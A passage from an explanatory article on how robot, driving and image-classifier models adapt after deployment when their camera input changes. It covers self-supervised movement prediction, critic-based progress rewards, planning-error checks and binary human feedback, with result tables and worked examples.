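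*AnyCamVLA* (2026) avoids new demonstrations by changing the policy's input rather than the policy. A second model redraws each picture as the original camera would have seen it, which adds about 30 milliseconds per frame. Redrawing is equivalent to subtracting ESA's offset, except that the conversion is only approximate. It can fail if a single camera has moved far from its old position or if objects hide large parts of the scene, because the moved camera's picture then lacks surfaces that the original camera would have shown.

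### Predicting the robot's own movement

*Self-Supervised Policy Adaptation during Deployment* (Hansen, Jangir and colleagues, 2020) proposed a repair that, unlike the previous two, uses what the robot learns by moving. The robot's software records every command it sends, so it can check whether the pictures agree with those commands without a person having to say whether the task succeeded.

The network has an image encoder, which turns a picture into features, and two heads that use them. The action head chooses the next movement. The prediction head takes the features of two successive pictures and estimates which movement led from the first to the second.

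1. Before deployment, rewards in a simulator train the encoder and the action head. The recorded movements train the encoder and the prediction head.
2. After deployment, the action head chooses a movement from the current picture, and the robot carries it out.
3. The camera takes another picture. The prediction head estimates the movement from the two pictures.
4. The software calculates the squared difference between the estimated movement and the command.
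5. One gradient step changes the encoder and the prediction head to reduce this difference. The action head stays frozen.
6. The action head chooses the next movement using features from the updated encoder, and the process continues until the end of the episode.

Unlike entropy minimisation, this method has the correct answer on record.

Hansen and colleagues trained policies in simulation and tested them on a real arm, with 25 runs per setting. In one task the arm had to reach a red disc, and in the other it had to push a yellow cube onto the disc. A patterned tablecloth changed the background and increased friction, and moving disco lights changed the colours.

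| Task and setting | Plain policy | Trained with varied scenes | Movement prediction in training only | Movement prediction in training and deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach, tablecloth | 48% | 80% | 56% | 80% |
| Reach, disco lights | 72% | 76% | 88% | 92% |
| Push, ordinary table | 88% | 88% | 92% | 100% |
| Push, tablecloth | 60% | 64% | 64% | 88% |
| Push, disco lights | 60% | 68% | 72% | 84% |

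The last two columns isolate the effect of adapting after deployment. The improvement from 72% to 84% in the bottom row is three more successes in 25 runs, so the individual figures are rough. Adaptation helped in 31 of 36 simulated and real environments. Updates that accumulated over an episode usually worked better than updates discarded after each step, and episodes ten times as long caused no collapse.

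Adapting by movement prediction hurt performance in a maze game where the player chose among a few fixed moves. When the maze's lighting changed, it lowered the average score from 239 to −460. Adapting by guessing how far the software had rotated a picture, which involves no movement by the player, raised the average score from −84 to 312. Hansen and colleagues suggest that movement prediction suits controlling an arm and rotation prediction suits tasks that require understanding a scene.

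These 2020 results come from small networks, and the arm's camera was uncalibrated but never deliberately moved. They show that commands can guide the repair of an image encoder, but not which encoding changes they can help detect.

### Which changes the robot's commands can expose

A robot can detect that its camera is mirrored by comparing the movement it predicts with the movement in the pictures. When it moves its gripper to the right, the pictures show the gripper moving left, so the prediction is wrong every time. The robot could not detect the mirroring from unlabelled pictures of symmetric scenes alone.

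Detecting the mirror doesn't guarantee the right repair. In a simplified network, the encoder multiplies the gripper's position in the picture by *k*, and the prediction head multiplies the change in this feature by *w*. After training, both equal 1. The robot then moves 1 cm to the right in front of a mirrored camera, so the measured change is −1, the estimated movement is −wk and the squared error is

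(1 + wk)² = 4.

If only the encoder can change, gradient descent lowers *k* to −1, which brings the error to zero and gives the action head positions with the correct sign again. If *w* can change too, it could become −1 instead, and the prediction would be perfect but the action head would still receive mirrored positions. If *k* and *w* start exactly equal, small gradient steps shrink both towards zero, which erases the gripper's position from the features. If they start slightly unequal, the smaller one changes sign.

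Hansen and colleagues found that freezing the prediction head after deployment made almost no difference. But they were testing changes in colours, backgrounds and lighting, and this example suggests freezing the head when the camera is mirrored.

A camera twice as far away is also detectable, because a 2 cm movement now looks like a 1 cm one. A sideways shift is harder to detect. In the simplified network, it shifts the gripper's apparent position by the same amount in both pictures, so the change between them stays correct, even though this shift made the first policy above reach 33 cm instead of 30. A real prediction head receives the features of both pictures separately, so it might detect an unusual position, but nothing ensures that it will.

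Swapped colour channels could escape detection for another reason. If the arm is grey, exchanging red and blue leaves it grey, so the pictures still match the commands while the robot reaches. But the red disc looks blue, and a policy that looks for a red disc may not find it. The commands only provide information about the parts of the picture that the robot's movements affect. They also can't restore detail that a lossy encoding has removed.

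A newer method uses the same comparison in the opposite direction, for policies that predict what the camera will show after a movement. *Test-Time Training for Visual Foresight Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) trains such a policy on the difference between the predicted picture and the actual one, and filters out some updates. The actual picture serves as the correct answer, so this method also works without a person or a reward. The paper describes the method as only a partial remedy.

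### Learning from progress and success

A policy can match its commands to its pictures and still fail at the task, so other methods try to measure success directly. In a simulator, a program can check whether a cup is on a plate. A robot in a real kitchen has no such program, so another model usually has to estimate whether the task succeeded.

*EVOLVE-VLA* (Bai, Gao and Shou, 2025) trains a policy with a critic called VLAC. The critic receives two pictures and the instruction, and returns a score from −100 to 100 for how much closer the task is to completion in the second picture than in the first. The policy attempts the task several times from the same starting state, with some randomness in its movements. Training then makes movements from the attempts with above-average progress more likely and movements from the others less likely.

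A single comparison between the first and last pictures proved unreliable for long tasks. The method therefore compares each picture with a recent milestone and accumulates the scores. If *v* is the progress so far and *c* is the critic's latest score,

new v = v + (100 − v) × c/100.

Scores of 40, 50 and −20 bring total progress to 40, then 70, then 64. The rule prevents one wrong score from wiping out the total, but it can also hide a real accident. If the robot has reached 90 and then drops the cup, a score of −50 lowers the total only to 85.

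Bai and colleagues report gains of 8.6% on long tasks and 22.0% when the policy had started from a single demonstration. On tasks without demonstrations, success rose from 0% to 20.8%. These gains come from practising tasks rather than from correcting for a moved camera. Each update requires a group of attempts from the same starting point. A simulator can restore that point instantly, but in a real kitchen someone has to put the objects back.

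Other methods need fewer attempts. *On-the-Fly VLA Adaptation via Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates the policy within a single attempt, using estimated progress after each step as the reward. It doesn't forecast future rewards, because one attempt provides too little data to learn to do so reliably. *Retrieve-then-Steer* (2026) keeps the policy frozen and stores attempts that a critic judges successful, then uses them to steer later ones. The critic misses some successes, but its positive judgments are highly reliable, and a small memory without errors worked better than a large one with them.

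Judging a robot's progress is harder when the robot is failing, because progress can go backwards and then recover. After an encoding change, this is also when the judgement is most needed. *HELP* (2026) tests critics on both expert and flawed attempts. Its own critic had an average error of 6.4 on expert attempts at familiar tasks and 7.6 overall.

The critic also depends on a camera. If the robot is told to put the cup on the left-hand plate and the camera is mirrored, a critic that sees the same images will reward the robot for choosing the wrong plate. Practice would then make the mistake more consistent. Mirroring would not affect feedback from a scale under the correct plate or a person in the room. *Trust Your Instincts* (2026) uses the policy's own confidence as the learning signal, which depends even more on the images.

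### A driving model that checks its plan against the car's motion

Self-driving systems have an unusually cheap source of outside information, because a car continuously measures its own position. Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, use it to adapt models that turn camera images into a planned path. An ordinary entropy objective makes the perception part more confident about what is on the road, but confidence there doesn't guarantee a better path. The researchers add a second objective that compares an earlier plan with where the car went:

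planning error = (planned position − observed position)².

For each new picture, the method slightly changes the gains and offsets in selected normalisation layers, keeping them close to a running average of earlier values. It then recalculates the previous plan with the changed parameters. If the recalculated plan is closer to the car's observed position, the method keeps the change. Otherwise it restores the earlier values.

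The main tests used recorded drives with severe image noise. For a model called UniAD, the average distance between planned and actual positions was 0.94 m on clean images, 1.38 m on noisy ones and 1.25 m on noisy ones after adaptation, so adaptation removed 29.5% of the error added by the noise. The next table separates the effects of the two signals. All three rows include the safeguards on updates.

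| Signal | Distance error recovered | Collision rate recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Perception confidence only | 1.4% | 18.9% |
| Observed motion only | 20.2% | −6.3% |
| Both | 29.5% | 34.8% |

Using observed motion alone brought the path closer to the recorded one but slightly increased predicted collisions. A path can be closer on average and still cross another car's path at the wrong moment. Removing the check that rejects harmful updates also eliminated the method's benefit for collisions, with a recovery of −1.5%.

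Across six models, the method recovered on average 36.4% of the distance error and 30.0% of the collision rate. It took 20 milliseconds per picture. It also helped with fog, snow, changed brightness and a combination of blur and positioning errors. Fang and colleagues did not test a moved camera.

In the recorded drives, the adapting model never controlled the car. The observed positions show what the original driver did, so they give the model useful, delayed labels from a competent driver without requiring it to act.

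The same signal could be weaker in a car that follows the model's plans. Suppose the model wrongly plans to drift half a metre to the left. In a recording where the driver went straight, the planning error is 0.25 m². If the model is steering, the car drifts left as planned, and the error is zero. Comparing the plan with the car's actual path would still detect a skid or a steering fault, but not a bad plan that the car carries out perfectly.

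The paper's tests only partly address this. In one simulation, the model adapted in a single step before the final path was set, and the program then carried out that path. The method recovered 9.3% of the lost driving score. In an example where UniAD controlled a simulated car throughout, the unadapted model hit a vehicle that cut in and the adapted one finished the route, but one avoided collision is weak evidence that adaptation makes driving safer.

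### Getting feedback without a body

The recorded drives suggest that a model can get useful feedback without moving. An image classifier, for example, can get it from a person who marks its answers right or wrong. *Test-Time Adaptation with Binary Feedback* (Lee, Chottananurak and colleagues, 2025) describes BiTTA, a method built around this kind of feedback.

BiTTA runs the model several times on each picture while randomly switching off some of its internal signals. It uses right-or-wrong feedback on the pictures with the least confident predictions. A "right" makes the model more likely to repeat its answer, and a "wrong" makes it less likely. For the remaining pictures, BiTTA reinforces the model's answer if the runs with signals switched off agree with the ordinary run.

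BiTTA's accuracy was on average 13.3 points higher than that of competing methods on three collections of corrupted photographs. It also beat a method that received full labels. A full label contains more information than the yes-or-no feedback BiTTA receives, so this advantage must come partly from how BiTTA selects pictures and updates the model.

People answer the yes-or-no question much faster and with fewer errors. Lee and colleagues cite 2010 measurements by Joshi and colleagues, in which people took 11.7 seconds to choose among 50 classes and made errors 12.7% of the time. A yes-or-no comparison took them 1.6 seconds, with errors 0.8% of the time.

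How much such an answer reveals depends on how often the model is right. If its accuracy is *q*, the average information in bits is

−q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q).

Right-or-wrong feedback on a prediction provides 1 bit of information when the model is 50% accurate, but only 0.14 bits when it is 2% accurate, because the feedback is then almost always "wrong", which rules out only one class. BiTTA is therefore better suited to a model that has lost part of its accuracy than to one that an encoding change has reduced to guessing.

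The warehouse camera with its left and right arrows is an exception. There are only two possible answers, so a single reply of "wrong" identifies the correct one and shows that the image is mirrored. BiTTA might still respond slowly. The feedback lowers the probability of the wrong answers on a few pictures, while the agreement rule reinforces equally wrong answers on all the others. With the two parts weighted equally, as in the paper's experiments, their effects would cancel if every prediction had the same confidence. The feedback outweighs the agreement rule if it concerns less confident predictions, since those produce larger updates. The effect of feedback is about ten times as strong at 90% confidence as at 99%. A simple program that swapped left and right after a few "wrong" replies would be faster, but only because its author had foreseen that the image might be mirrored.

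A camera can also act without a robot body, by changing its own settings. If bright sunlight has clipped two surfaces to the same maximum pixel value, a second picture with a shorter exposure can recover the difference between them, which labels for the first picture could not restore.

Changing the exposure doesn't by itself show which setting is best. A program could try several exposures and keep the one that makes a classifier most confident, but the classifier could be confident and wrong. Changing the exposure also doesn't reveal whether the picture is mirrored, but turning the camera does. When an ordinary camera pans to the right, objects in the picture move left. If they move right, the picture is mirrored.

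Even a fixed camera can provide this evidence if somebody has recorded which way the belt runs, because the boxes in a mirrored video travel in the wrong direction. This check requires a fact about the scene from outside the images, but the system doesn't have to cause the movement. This agrees with the later research on goggles, in which active movement was a rich source of information but probably not the only possible one.

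### What the feedback costs

A robot that learns by trial and error will sometimes fail. A policy that succeeds 60% of the time with a moved camera fails about 40 times in 100 attempts, and a method that adds randomness to explore new movements may fail more often at first. In a simulator these failures only use computing time, but near a knife, a stove or a patient they may be unacceptable. Reversed vision adds another danger, because the usual correction for a miss makes the next miss larger. Comparing commands with pictures is safer than learning from success, since the robot can make small movements in empty space. The driving model also avoids physical trials by testing an update on the previous picture, but this test checks agreement with past motion, not whether the next plan is safe.

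Feedback can take anywhere from milliseconds to years to arrive. A robot can compare a command with the next picture almost at once, but it may not be able to estimate whether it succeeded until the task ends. When an AI clears a woman in breast screening, no one may know whether it was right until her next visit three years later. A classifier can get feedback sooner than a robot halfway through a long task if a person presses a button to mark its answers right or wrong.

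Adaptation can correct the wrong part of a system, and the resulting harm is the hardest to measure. In a simulated test, Hansen and colleagues changed the cube's mass, size and friction, and the robot arm's position and speed, but left the camera unchanged. Adapting the image encoder still raised success from 48% to 76%. The encoder had learned to compensate for the physical changes. If somebody later restored the original cube and arm settings but kept the updated encoder, its features could be wrong for normal images.

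A report that the robot missed the cup gives even less guidance, because the camera may have moved, the arm may be out of alignment or the cup may have slipped. A few fixed marks on the table would help separate these causes. If the camera has moved, the marks appear in new places in the image. If the marks are where they should be but the gripper isn't, the arm is the more likely cause. If both are where they should be, the image encoder should probably stay as it is.
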